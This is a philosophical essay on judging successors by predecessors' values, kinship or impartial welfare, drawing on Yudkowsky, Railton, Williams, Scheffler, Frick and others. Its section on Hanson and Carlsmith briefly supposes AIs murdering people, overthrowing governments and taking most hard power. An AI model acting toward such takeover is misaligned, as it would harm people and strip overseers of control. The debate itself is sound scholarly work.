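The comparison with a body is the weak part of Johnson's argument. Cells in a healthy body work together, while members of a species compete for food and mates, sometimes in ways that harm the species as a whole. It is also unclear what it means for a species to continue as it changes. The aurochs, the wild ox of Europe and Asia, survives only as domestic cattle, which now weigh about 420 million tonnes in total. Someone who thinks the aurochs had an interest in continuing has to decide whether the existence of cattle in feedlots satisfies that interest.

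People who agree with Singer can still want to save species. Our World in Data mentions the argument that species have value "in and of themselves", and illustrates it with the wonder and beauty people find in them. A cathedral can be valuable in that way without having interests. Such value is a reason to protect tigers, but it doesn't mean the tiger species has a standpoint of its own.

### What "good for the Earth" could mean

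Whether humans have been good for the Earth depends on what is being judged. Humans have reduced the total amount of life. Bar-On and colleagues report that the mass of plants, which make up most living matter, has roughly halved since civilisation began. Humans have also reduced the number of species, but they have greatly increased the total mass of mammals. Their effect on the welfare of all creatures that can feel is unclear, because nobody knows whether most wild animals have lives worth living. If most don't, a world with fewer of them could be better.

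In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the conservationist Aldo Leopold judged actions by whether they tend to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community, meaning the soils, waters, plants and animals of a place taken together. The philosopher Tom Regan objected that this could justify killing a person to save a rare wildflower, and called such views "environmental fascism".

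Stability may also not always be desirable. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned many of the microbes then alive but later made animals possible. Anyone judging the change by its effect on the existing community would have had to call it a disaster.

### A complaint without a veto

In the thought experiment about apes and human evolution, only the apes get to choose. Mammoths and junglefowl have no say, but they could still have grounds for complaint. If a town dams a river and floods a farm upstream, the farmer has a grievance even if the dam does far more good than harm. Because the town gains from a project that harms him, it owes him at least some effort to reduce the damage. It would owe him this even if nobody had told him about the dam. Animals, like babies, can't state a grievance, but people can still take account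 of what they stand to lose.

It doesn't follow that every species should have a veto over the decision. There are millions of species, and almost any change is bad for some of them, as is leaving things as they are. If human evolution had stopped, mammoths might still be alive, but there would be no dogs. A veto would also block many attempts to repair past damage, such as the return of wolves to Europe, which is bad for many deer. And because a veto doesn't depend on how large the gains and losses are, a slight loss to one species of beetle could block a great benefit to everything else.

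Defenders of strong animal rights want animals to have more than a right to complain. Regan thought it wrong to treat animals merely as resources, however much people gain by it. His view comes close to giving animals a veto over factory farming, but it doesn't give them one over human existence, because people can live without factory farming.

The chicken's complaint is more complicated than the mammoth's because a meat chicken would never have existed without the industry that bred it. If its life is worth living, it is hard to claim that the industry has made it worse off overall, although the same bird might have done better with more room. If its life is worse than no life at all, the industry harmed it simply by creating it.

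A contributor to another online discussion suggested that animals of the past, if they could, might have stopped humans from becoming so intelligent or made sure that humans cared about animals. The second option would have addressed much of the chickens' complaint without preventing human evolution. It would probably have helped the mammoths less, because the people who hunted them needed to eat.

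## Judging by what the predecessors valued

The retired fisherman could be lonely and still think that his daughter's career had turned out wonderfully. Predecessors can likewise judge successors by what they themselves value rather than by what they gain. By this standard, the survival of the lineage and the fate of the mammoths matter only if the predecessors cared about them.

The argument for this standard is that predecessors have only their own values to judge by. Even someone who wants humanity not to steer the future is acting on a value, such as tolerance or a love of variety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that values that sound cosmopolitan exist in human brains just as much as values that sound merely human.

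This doesn't make everyone selfish, since a person may care a great deal about whether other creatures get what they want. It doesn't refute moral realism either. A realist thinks that predecessors' values can be mistaken, but a realist who wants to check has to use their own judgement, even if they doubt it.

### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky goes much further, claiming that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, both human morals and the standards people use to revise them. He thinks a good outcome would be a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us and whose life stories we could never understand. But the wish for such a future is itself a human value, and he sees no reason to expect that future unless something with that value helps to shape it.

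Yudkowsky argues by removing one human value at a time. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, could feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another mind might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last mind is possible. He thinks all these futures would be close to worthless, although each lacks only one value.

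Whether that is right depends on how values combine. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of ten things that people care about. A future that gets 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if its worth is their product. Yudkowsky's argument needs only a few values to combine by multiplication. Conscious experience is a good candidate. Boredom is a weaker one, since some people would be content with a universe that repeated a single blissful experience.

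He also argues that a lost value would not come back by itself. He regards human boredom as a peculiar product of evolution, not something every sufficiently clever mind would eventually develop. Most minds that were trying to maximise something would explore for as long as exploring helped, and then repeat the best option they had found. His usual example is a mind that only wants as many paperclips as possible, which would have no reason to restore a value it had never held.

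Another argument is that pursuing a slightly wrong goal very hard can lead to a very different outcome from pursuing the right one. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who only wants as little suffering as possible would probably agree about sending painkillers to a hospital, and about most other ordinary choices. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

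A major objection starts from the fact that both of these people are human. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition, or a life of pleasant illusions, so Yudkowsky's argument seems to imply that their ideal futures would be worthless too. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, most people may find one another's ideal futures worthless. A person's own values also shift a little when they read a book or fall in love, so by the same reasoning they could trust only their present self.

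Yudkowsky does not hold this extreme view, and he could reply that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient empirical claim that still needs a defence. He thinks many humans would make a future far better than paperclips. If so, value can survive at least some differences, and the fragility argument does not establish how many. The argument gives good reason to doubt that successors will automatically keep their predecessors' values, but much weaker reason to think that any small departure would be a disaster, especially where nobody is pursuing a single goal with enormous power, as was the case when humans evolved.

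### Aristotle and abolition

Predecessors' values can mean the values they actually held or their reflective values, the ones they would have held if they had learned more and thought longer. Hanson, who argues that AIs are our descendants, asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make later people more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have been given the values they have. He asks instead whether the Greeks, judging by their reflective values, would be glad too.

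Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves, and that slavery benefits them as well as their masters. By the values he held, abolition was therefore a change for the worse, since it took masters away from people he thought needed them. By his reflective values, the ones he would hold after thinking it through, abolition may have been a change for the better. In a traditional story that Carlsmith describes, someone explains to Aristotle why nobody is by nature another person's property, and Aristotle comes to agree. If the story is right, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own lights.

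How plausible the story is depends on why Aristotle defended slavery. Part of his case was a factual claim about what some people's minds can do, which better evidence could refute without changing his basic values. But some evidence was already available in Athens, where Pasion, who died shortly before Aristotle first arrived, had started as a slave and become the city's leading banker. Another part of his case was practical. He wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and seeing a modern textile mill might have resolved that. If he also valued hierarchy for its own sake, neither the evidence nor the mill would have been enough to change his mind.

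Hanson doubts that reasoning had much to do with how human values changed, and attributes the changes more to competition, chance and economic growth. That doesn't settle whether the changes were progress, but if the Greeks would have rejected modern values even after full reflection, much of the modern world fails both versions of the standard. Hanson thinks people today should be reluctant to control future values, just as we are glad the Greeks were. Carlsmith points out that, by the same comparison, people today should expect the future to horrify them too, even on reflection, which is awkward for Hanson. Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be.

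Not all Greeks agreed with Aristotle, who also reports that some of his contemporaries thought slavery contrary to nature. The slaves of Athens were predecessors too, and many of them would presumably have welcomed their own freedom without further reflection.

### Two accounts of reflection

Philosophers have tried to define good reflection more exactly. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk will make him feel worse and clear fluids will help. Railton also imagines a version of Lonnie who knows everything relevant about his body and situation and reasons without error. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what this informed self would want the actual Lonnie to want.

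The informed self gives advice because its own wants would often be a poor guide. The informed Lonnie has no use for a medical textbook because he already knows what it contains, but he might well want the actual Lonnie to read one.

Railton's account is about what is good *for* a person. To judge successors by it, we have to ask the adviser a different question, such as what a fully informed Aristotle would want the actual Aristotle to hope for from later generations.

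In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) offers a collective account that he devised as a goal for a very powerful AI. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It includes only the wishes on which they would converge.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified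 by it. Information alone might not give this result, which also depends on Fred's wish to be a better person.

Yudkowsky names three difficulties with extrapolating anyone in this way:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might end up wanting any of several incompatible things.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred will complain if he gets a banana and also if he doesn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual Fred, who might agree at once, agree after years of education, or find it incomprehensible.

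For Yudkowsky, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so combining people's wishes is not a simple majority vote. He also wants people's remote future selves to have more power to forbid than to command. If those selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it all. He soon had doubts about building such rules in from the start and said he might scrap the whole scheme. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version, in which the AI would act on whatever most existing humans would predictably want if their wishes were extrapolated in this way.

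The two accounts could differ over abolition. Railton's method looks at what an improved Aristotle would want, and if he would still favour slavery, abolition was bad by his reflective values. Yudkowsky's method, applied to everyone alive at the time, would also include what improved versions of the slaves would want, and they would probably strongly oppose an improved Aristotle who still wanted slaves.

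### When the route changes the destination

Both accounts work best if reflection leads a person to one particular set of values, and it may not. Suppose a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists. It contains no false statements or bad logic, and a generous man learns that it would work on him too. After reading it, he would think the book had improved his values, while his friends would think it had corrupted them. If he had spent ten years as a nurse before reading it, it might not have changed him. So two versions of the same man could read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with opposite values.

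Factual questions don't raise this problem in the same way. Two students who read their textbooks in different orders and disagree about the boiling point of water can measure it. But if a person's reflective values are whatever reflection produces, there is nothing else to check them against. A moral realist can say that one route reached the truth and the other didn't, but that would make the moral truth the standard, and the predecessors' values would only be evidence about it.

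Asking the man which route he prefers doesn't help much, because he may be torn about that too or choose badly. Asking his reflective self is circular. Someone brainwashed by a cult, for example, will usually approve of the brainwashing.

Full information might also turn him into somebody he wouldn't recognise. One philosopher drawn to this approach imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which are probably not conscious, and it can't explain to him why they appeal to it. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or its values have gone wrong.

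The best reply is to look for what most of the endpoints have in common, rather than for a single endpoint. A person's possible reflective selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them will want to torture cats, so torturing cats would be a mistake by that person's values. Yudkowsky similarly wants an AI to leave options open wherever the extrapolation diverges. If nearly every reasonable course of study would have led Aristotle to condemn slavery, abolition was good by his reflective values. If only half would have, it is unclear whether abolition was good by those values.

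This works fairly well for clear cases, but someone still has to decide which courses of study count as reasonable, and their own values will probably influence the choice.

### Extrapolating an ape

Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. After some years of education he could form a view about it, although different possible Freds might form different views. No amount of education would enable an ape to form a view about human evolution. To find out what an ancestral ape would have thought of it, someone would first have to make the ape able to understand the question, by giving it language, the idea of a species and some grasp of very long timespans. The ape would also need some way to weigh its own kind's losses against the gains of remote descendants.

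Any of these additions could bring in values that the ape never had. An ape that thinks as humans do will probably like much of what humans like, including being intelligent. An equally intelligent ape with a male chimpanzee's hostility to neighbouring communities might mainly care whose descendants had won, while one with a bonobo's temperament might care more about whether everyone got along. Yudkowsky jokes that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's extrapolated volition. A genius built out of an ape has more in common with the ape than the plant has with Fred, but it may not have enough in common to speak for the ape.

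It is safer to rely on what apes seem to care about on their own. They avoid pain and hunger and seek companions. Researchers in Guinea have watched chimpanzee mothers carry their dead infants for weeks, which suggests a strong attachment, though nobody knows what the mothers understood about death. The ancestral apes probably had some of these concerns too.

These concerns are simple, which may make them less fragile than human values. An ape that cared only about ripe fruit and safety from leopards would find little wrong with a supermarket, since it offers both. But apes mostly want these things for themselves and a few animals around them, and a mother who wants her own infant to live may not care about remote descendants. We can use her values to judge human evolution only if we extend her concern to them. If we do, modern humans do rather well, because nearly all children in most countries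 now survive to adulthood, whereas perhaps half did for most of history.

An ape's aversion to pain may be easier to generalise. If all of its descendants lived in constant agony, it would be hard to call that future good by any plausible extension of the ape's values, but this rules out only the very worst successions.

### Whether the dead can lose anything

The ancestral apes died long before there were any humans, but we can still judge humans by what those apes valued. The international ban on commercial whaling that took effect in the 1980s ranks high by the values of someone who loved whales and died in 1950, even though they never heard of it. It is harder to say whether the ban was also good *for* them, and philosophers disagree about whether anything that happens after a death can benefit or harm the person who died.

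Joel Feinberg argues in *Harm to Others* (1984) that events after a person's death can harm that person. He understands harm as a setback to someone's interests, and people have interests in things they never experience. He imagines a woman who devotes thirty years to a major project. It collapses a month before she dies, but her friends hide this from her and she dies content. Most people would agree that something bad has happened to her. If the project collapses shortly after her death instead, her experience is exactly the same, so it is hard to see why the later date would keep the collapse from being bad for her.

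The obvious objection goes back to Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes. The woman's undertaking collapsed only after she died, when there was nobody left to harm. In the version with the deception, she was at least alive when she was deceived.

George Pitcher answers the objection in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), and Feinberg adopts his answer. They hold that the victim is the woman as she was when alive, and that her corpse can't be harmed. This doesn't require the collapse to cause anything in the past. Pitcher points out that if the world were destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would have been true throughout Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. Likewise, the later collapse makes it true that the woman was working all along for something that would fail.

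This explains who the victim is, but it oddly implies that she was already worse off during years when everything seemed to be going well, which Feinberg accepts. Even if she was harmed, it doesn't follow that every frustrated wish is a harm. Derek Parfit describes meeting a stranger with a serious illness and hoping that the stranger recovers. If the stranger recovers years later and we never hear about it, it seems strange to say that our own lives have gone better. Feinberg's case is persuasive largely because the undertaking was so central to the woman's life.

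If Pitcher is right, an ape mother might be harmed by her infant's death the day after her own, because its survival mattered so much to her. She had no comparable interest in what her remote descendants would become, so human evolution could not have harmed her in this way.

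## Judging by kinship, descent and gradual change

*Partiality* means giving extra weight to others because of their relation to oneself, such as being kin or the same species. Parents show it when they spend their savings on schooling their own children rather than a cleverer child down the road, and they can do so without thinking their own children are better. By a standard based on partiality, a succession turned out well if the successors are the predecessors' own kind, or developed from that kind in the right way.

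People value partiality, but they are partial to particular beings more than to those beings' traits. The retired fisherman would still put his daughter ahead of a stranger who shared all his opinions.

### Williams and the human prejudice

In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defends favouring humans because they are human, against critics who call this a mere prejudice. A fire crew, for example, will enter a burning building on hearing that there is a human being inside, without asking how clever the person is. Williams says the critics assume that anyone who favours humans must believe that humans matter more to the universe. The universe has no point of view, so nothing matters to it, and people need only believe that humans matter more to *us*. *The Human Prejudice*, a University of Oregon announcement of a lecture he gave on the subject, quotes him as saying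 that his critics are the ones who "project human attitudes onto the universe".

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) sets out and defends Williams's argument that philosophers who give special weight to reason or self-awareness, and none to species, have no better justification than people who just favour humans. Anyone who justifies favouring humans by pointing to language or culture has to explain why these count for more than the remarkable things insects do. One answer is that a world with language is better, whoever is judging, but Williams thinks this brings back the idea of importance to the universe. Another is that people happen to care about language, but they also happen to care about human beings.

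*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, fairly objects that a reason that appeals to culture could also apply to some animals, so it does more than restate a preference for humans. The notes also treat the badness of suffering as a reasonable starting point for ethics, one that doesn't depend on any belief about the cosmos. If so, Williams hasn't shown that impartial views rest on a silly belief of that kind, though he has shown that partiality to humans doesn't.

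In Williams's best-known example, visitors from space who are wiser and better than humans conclude that the universe would be improved by removing human prejudices, or by removing humans. Williams doubts that someone who cares only about reason or happiness could refuse to help them. People who resist can appeal to loyalty to their species, much as people in a small nation might resist absorption by a larger one. He knows that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence, but he still thinks this one is respectable.

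Peter Singer would side with a fair and well-informed judge who found that removing humans was the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest, though he also thinks there might be reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau rightly replies that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

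### The charge of speciesism

Singer and Savulescu both think that favouring humans just because they are human is *speciesism*, a prejudice like racism. They think being human is no better a reason to favour someone than being white.

According to Williams, racists usually either discriminate without explaining themselves or give bad explanations, such as false claims about intelligence, while people who favour humans openly say that being human is the reason. Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, since a racist could be just as open about race. Grau grants that it is accidental but thinks the concern for humanity is at least as basic as any other value people might use to justify it.

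The depth of people's loyalty to humans is a poor defence of it, since loyalty to a race may be just as basic to some people, and that doesn't excuse it. A more promising approach is to look at what a loyalty permits. A mother may read bedtime stories only to her own son, but she may not steal medicine from the neighbours' son. Similarly, someone could rescue humans first from a fire and still think it wrong to keep hens in bare cages. Williams didn't think that partiality to humans excuses cruelty to animals either. On this approach, partiality could justify refusing to make way for successors, but not mistreating them once they existed.

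### Scheffler on attachment

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. He discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile and humanity faces extinction as the last generation grows old. Even though nobody would have to die early, he thinks most people would find this prospect unbearably depressing, and much of what they do would seem less worthwhile, such as searching for a cancer cure that will take fifty years to find.

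In a review of the book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves summarises his four kinds of reason for caring about future generations:

- *Interest*: the value of many of our activities depends on there being people after us.
- *Love*: many people love humanity, and the thought of its destruction distresses them.
- *Valuation*: people value things such as singing, friendship and jokes, which would end if humanity did.
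- *Reciprocity*: future people depend on us, and the value of our lives depends partly on them.

Scheffler calls this outlook conservative because it comes from a disposition to preserve what one already values. It doesn't depend on a duty to bring about as much good as possible.

Greaves objects that much of this describes our concern without justifying it. Someone who asks why they should care about future people learns that they would be upset if those people came to harm, which they may already know. She also thinks that reasons of interest would be grotesque if they were simply selfish, since quadrillions of lives may be at stake and we would be protecting them to feel better about our own. Scheffler rejects the selfish reading, but Greaves doubts that reasons of interest then add anything to his other reasons.

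Her objection matters a great deal to anyone trying to persuade a person who doesn't care, but it matters less when judging a succession from the predecessors' standpoint, because the question there is what the predecessors already care about.

Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that our concern about humanity's end is explained by attachment to humanity, not the wish to contribute to it. If other beings took over and could use a doctor's discoveries, she might be content if she had mainly wanted her work to be useful, but might not be if she was attached to humanity.

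Partial reasons may also come to conflict with impartial ones. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong humanity's existence will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening its end, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic choice.

### Frick on the value of humanity itself

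Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, defends the idea that humanity has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake, apart from how many happy lives it contains. He contrasts this with the reason that more happy people would live if humanity continued. A librarian who treasures a medieval manuscript will try to keep it safe, but she won't try to fill the shelves with copies. Similarly, someone could have a strong reason to prevent human extinction without having any reason to make the population as large as possible.

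Frick's claim is stronger than Williams needs. Williams says only that humans matter to humans, so his wise visitors could be indifferent to human extinction without being mistaken. If Frick is right, they would be overlooking something valuable. Frick's reason also applies to people who feel no love for humanity, whereas Scheffler's reasons depend on attachments that people actually have. But Frick's claim that humanity is valuable does not imply that it is better than anything else.

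If all that matters is how much value there is, people might have reason to exchange humanity for a more valuable successor. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose essay on conservatism Frick cites, held that we have reason to keep the particular valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Many people feel this way about old buildings. Frick's argument needs something like Cohen's view to count against replacement by a superior successor.

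It also needs an account of what it takes for humanity to survive, which Frick leaves open, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’*. Her own definition is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She includes bodies because it may matter to us that humans are the ones who go on achieving things. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, is not persuaded and asks why this kind of kinship should matter enough to guide a rational choice between policies. Williams would presumably reply that it matters to us and that no further reason is needed.

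### Whether fear of AI is hostility to outsiders

Robin Hanson, who argues from natural selection that AIs are our descendants, also accuses people who fear them of prejudice. In his view, the idea of powerful beings unlike ourselves sets off a general fear of difference, and "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words for the result. Carlsmith reconstructs the charge in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
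2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality to one's own group.

Carlsmith replies that some differences warrant fear. His example is Bob, who, unlike most people, likes to murder. It is reasonable to be afraid if Bob gains power, and often to try to control him. People have often mistaken harmless strangers for Bobs, and Carlsmith thinks we should be very wary of doing so, but tolerance has never meant tolerating everything. He adds that people who worry about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and don't mind that they run on silicon.

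The argument therefore depends on whether Hanson is right about the facts. He expects AIs to think roughly as humans do, because people will design them for jobs that humans do now, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain them. He also expects future humans to have values very unlike ours even without AI. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that do human jobs will have human values. Hanson also assumes that laws protecting humans will still work once AIs have most of the hard power.

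Carlsmith says that if future humans' values would make the world worthless to us, we have a reason to steer the future more, rather than to worry less about AI. He is uneasy about this conclusion, but he denies that such steering amounts to brainwashing. Someone who diverts a rolling boulder from a button that would create Sally to one that will create Bill has not tampered with Sally's mind.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he had left out part of the charge, which is that people tend to imagine AIs as a single bloc opposed to humanity. The commenter argued that clever people could band together against everyone else but don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever, and that AIs might be just as divided. Another replied that unless many AIs were reliably on our side, the result might look much the same to us whether or not they were united.

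The argument between Hanson and Carlsmith has less to do with partiality than it seems. If AIs are likely to kill people, an impartial judge would fear them too, so Carlsmith's reply doesn't need any loyalty to humanity. If AIs are harmless, preferring humans still need not be a form of hatred, just as a man can leave his house to his niece without hating his neighbours.

### Llamas and grandchildren

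The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes the replacement of humanity solely because she is partial to humans. People who would welcome AI successors often ask her why anything valuable must be biological and human. She agrees that a theory of value with that requirement would be hard to justify, but she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she doesn't want people to choose extinction for the sake of one.

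She accepts very gradual change, in which each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, with no particular moment of replacement. She compares this to human evolution from chimps, presumably meaning from the ancestors we share with them. She contrasts it with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet.

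Suppose a computer ran the lives of her family and their descendants at enormous speed, and the remote descendants then came out to repopulate the world. Speed is not her main worry. She thinks this might be fine if the computer ran every life in full, because she values her children for themselves and not only as a way of getting grandchildren. She is unsure whether she would be willing to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant.

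The llama case combines several things people might object to. The llamas are not the chimps' descendants, the chimps never agreed to the change, and sterilising anyone against their will is wrong, whatever their species. To see whether kinship matters by itself, we can imagine that the chimps become so fond of the llamas that they freely stop having infants and raise llamas instead. The llamas then haven't wronged anybody, but someone partial to chimps could still be sorry that there were no more chimps.

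One participant in a related discussion would accept replacement if people freely chose to raise artificial beings instead of having children, or if organic life became impossible. Otherwise, the participant thought that any successors worth handing the world to could live alongside us. That seems a reasonable test of their character, at least while there is enough room for everyone.

One commenter objected to Panickssery's appeal to biology because people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and many work hard to control it. This is true, but most people who notice that urge would rather not have it, while few parents wish they loved their own children no more than they love strangers.

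### When every generation approves

Even if each generation approves of the next, the values of later generations can drift to a point that the founders would hate. For example, the founders might be at 0 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures some value. Each generation accepts successors within 10 points of its own position, and each new generation is 8 points higher than the last.

| Generation | Position | Verdict of the generation before | Verdict of the founders |
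|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 16 | accept | reject |
| 3 | 24 | accept | reject |
| 5 | 40 | accept | reject |
| 10 | 80 | accept | reject |

Each generation approves of the next, but the founders would reject every generation from the second step on. The tenth generation is 80 points away from the founders and would find them equally unacceptable.

Generations can drift away from their founders even if the moves aren't all in the same direction. Suppose the founders start at 50, and a coin toss decides whether each generation moves 8 points up or down. The tenth generation will be within 10 points of the founders only if exactly five moves go each way, which happens about a quarter of the time.

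Smaller steps delay the problem but don't remove it. Six million years is very roughly 250,000 generations. If the whole distance from the ancestral apes to us is 100 points, and the pace was even, each generation moved only 0.0004 points, too little for any mother to notice anything odd about her infant. But if the original apes approved only of descendants within 10 points of themselves, they would have stopped approving after about 25,000 generations, a tenth of the way to us.

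One argument for letting the chain of approvals decide is that the tenth generation has nine generations of predecessors besides the founders, and it isn't obvious why the founders should overrule them all. For example, a woman may hope that her great-grandchildren will keep her religion, but their parents will bring them up.

On the other hand, only the ninth generation approved of the tenth. The founders approved of children who were 8 points away, which doesn't show what they would think of descendants who were 80 points away. They might also have foreseen that values would keep moving by 8 points each generation, which could have given them good reason to refuse the first step even though they had no objection to the first generation itself. Or they could have tried to keep every later generation within 10 points of themselves. The first generation would then have used up 8 of those points,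 leaving only 2 for all the generations after it.

How the approvals came about also matters. The table would look the same whether good arguments changed each generation's mind or clever successors flattered or pressured it into agreeing, but only in the first case might the founders have changed their minds too, had they heard the arguments. Also, some good changes don't get approval in advance. One person who commented on Panickssery's argument had fought certain personal changes for months after 2010, but fully endorsed them by 2025.

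Only the founders' own verdict counts when judging the tenth generation from their standpoint, and later approvals can't override it. Those approvals are evidence that nobody had successors forced on them. Panickssery cares about that a great deal, and someone who cared about it more than about any particular value could reasonably accept the result at 80.

### Which relation makes someone kin

Another commenter asked Panickssery what she cares about in her own kind, and suggested DNA, shared culture or just an unbroken connection. These usually go together. Most children have their parents' genes, grow up in their home, speak their language and look a bit like them.

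Adoption and sperm donation separate genes from upbringing. Parents who adopt usually love the child as their own, while a sperm donor may feel little for children he has never met. So upbringing seems to matter more than genes within families, although many adopted people search for their birth parents.

Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, separates genes from culture with two stories. In one, aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants without any knowledge of life on Earth. He thinks we would still wish these descendants well, and might love them as fellow humans, but they would no longer share our projects or carry on anything we had made. In the other, aliens crash on the dying Earth of *The Children of Men*, eagerly take up human culture, and are soon arguing with the last old people about whether Hamlet was really mad. Crocker thinks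 the old people would regret the end of humanity less than they would if human culture were ending too.

Crocker concludes that most of Scheffler's reasons depend more on culture than on one generation producing the next. Scheffler also rejects a purely biological view, but he keeps the causal chain of generations. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whom Scheffler quotes with approval, puts more weight on descent. Bennett has a strong preference, which he cheerfully calls "unprincipled", for the human adventure to continue. He wants it to continue through descendants of his own species, not merely through animals that fit some general description. The kidnapped Calgarians' descendants would satisfy this preference, but the aliens who love *Hamlet* would not.

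Bennett's preference also counts against judging successors by resemblance. Suppose evolution on a distant planet happened to produce creatures exactly like humans, who had never heard of Earth. Their existence might be some comfort if humans died out, but it would be odd to say humanity had survived.

Savulescu imagines discovering instead that half the people we know are made of silicon. He thinks we wouldn't be very bothered, and infers that species membership doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that we would go on thinking of them as human, because our everyday idea of a human being isn't based on genetic code. That seems right, but these people are also our friends and colleagues, so the example can't show how we would feel about silicon strangers.

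An uploaded mind is made by copying someone's brain in detail and runs on a computer. It keeps the person's memory but loses the body. Whether uploads would still be us depends on what we are. *Animalism* is the view that each of us is a biological organism. If it is right, humans would be extinct in a world that contained only uploads. On the *psychological approach*, we are minds, and we continue to exist as long as enough of our memories, plans and character do. An upload could then be one of us if a computer can support the right mental states. Sauchelli doubts that it can, because he isn't yet convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

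He also imagines people who survive an environmental disaster by gradually replacing everything except their upper brains with machinery. They might later go back to living bodies. Even an animalist who counts future species descended from ours as "us" would have to call this our extinction, whereas many people would call it a narrow escape. Their intuition seems to depend more on memory and character than on the body. It wouldn't automatically extend to an AI that people built from scratch, which might have read everything written about Calgary but wouldn't remember growing up there.

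The ancestral apes are related to us in some of these ways and not in others. An unbroken line of mothers connects them to us, each of whom passed on her genes and raised her infant. But none of their memories have survived, and probably very little of their way of life. An ape that favored its own line could take some pride in human success, while one that favored creatures living much as it did would probably feel more at home with chimpanzees or bonobos than with us.

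## Judging impartially, by the lives the successors lead

Unlike an ape that favours its own descendants, an impartial judge gives nobody extra weight. By this standard, a succession turned out well if it made the lives in the world better overall, whoever leads them. Predecessors can adopt the standard as easily as anyone else, but they have no special say under it.

### Sidgwick's principle

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that from what he called the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. He thought anyone who reflected carefully could see this was true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, he was just as sure that he ought to prefer another's greater good to his own lesser good. He also felt strongly that he should tell the truth and keep his promises,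 but he didn't find those rules self-evident.

Suppose people clear a forest to make a farm, and a chimpanzee goes hungry. Her hunger counts as much as equal hunger in a child. If the farm feeds ten children who would otherwise have been just as hungry, the clearing was an improvement, even though it was bad for her and chimpanzees were there first.

Sidgwick thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any being that can feel. So an impartial judge of human evolution has to include chickens' welfare too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight billion people have an average welfare of 5, for a total of 40 billion. Twenty billion chickens with an average welfare of −2 would cancel that total.

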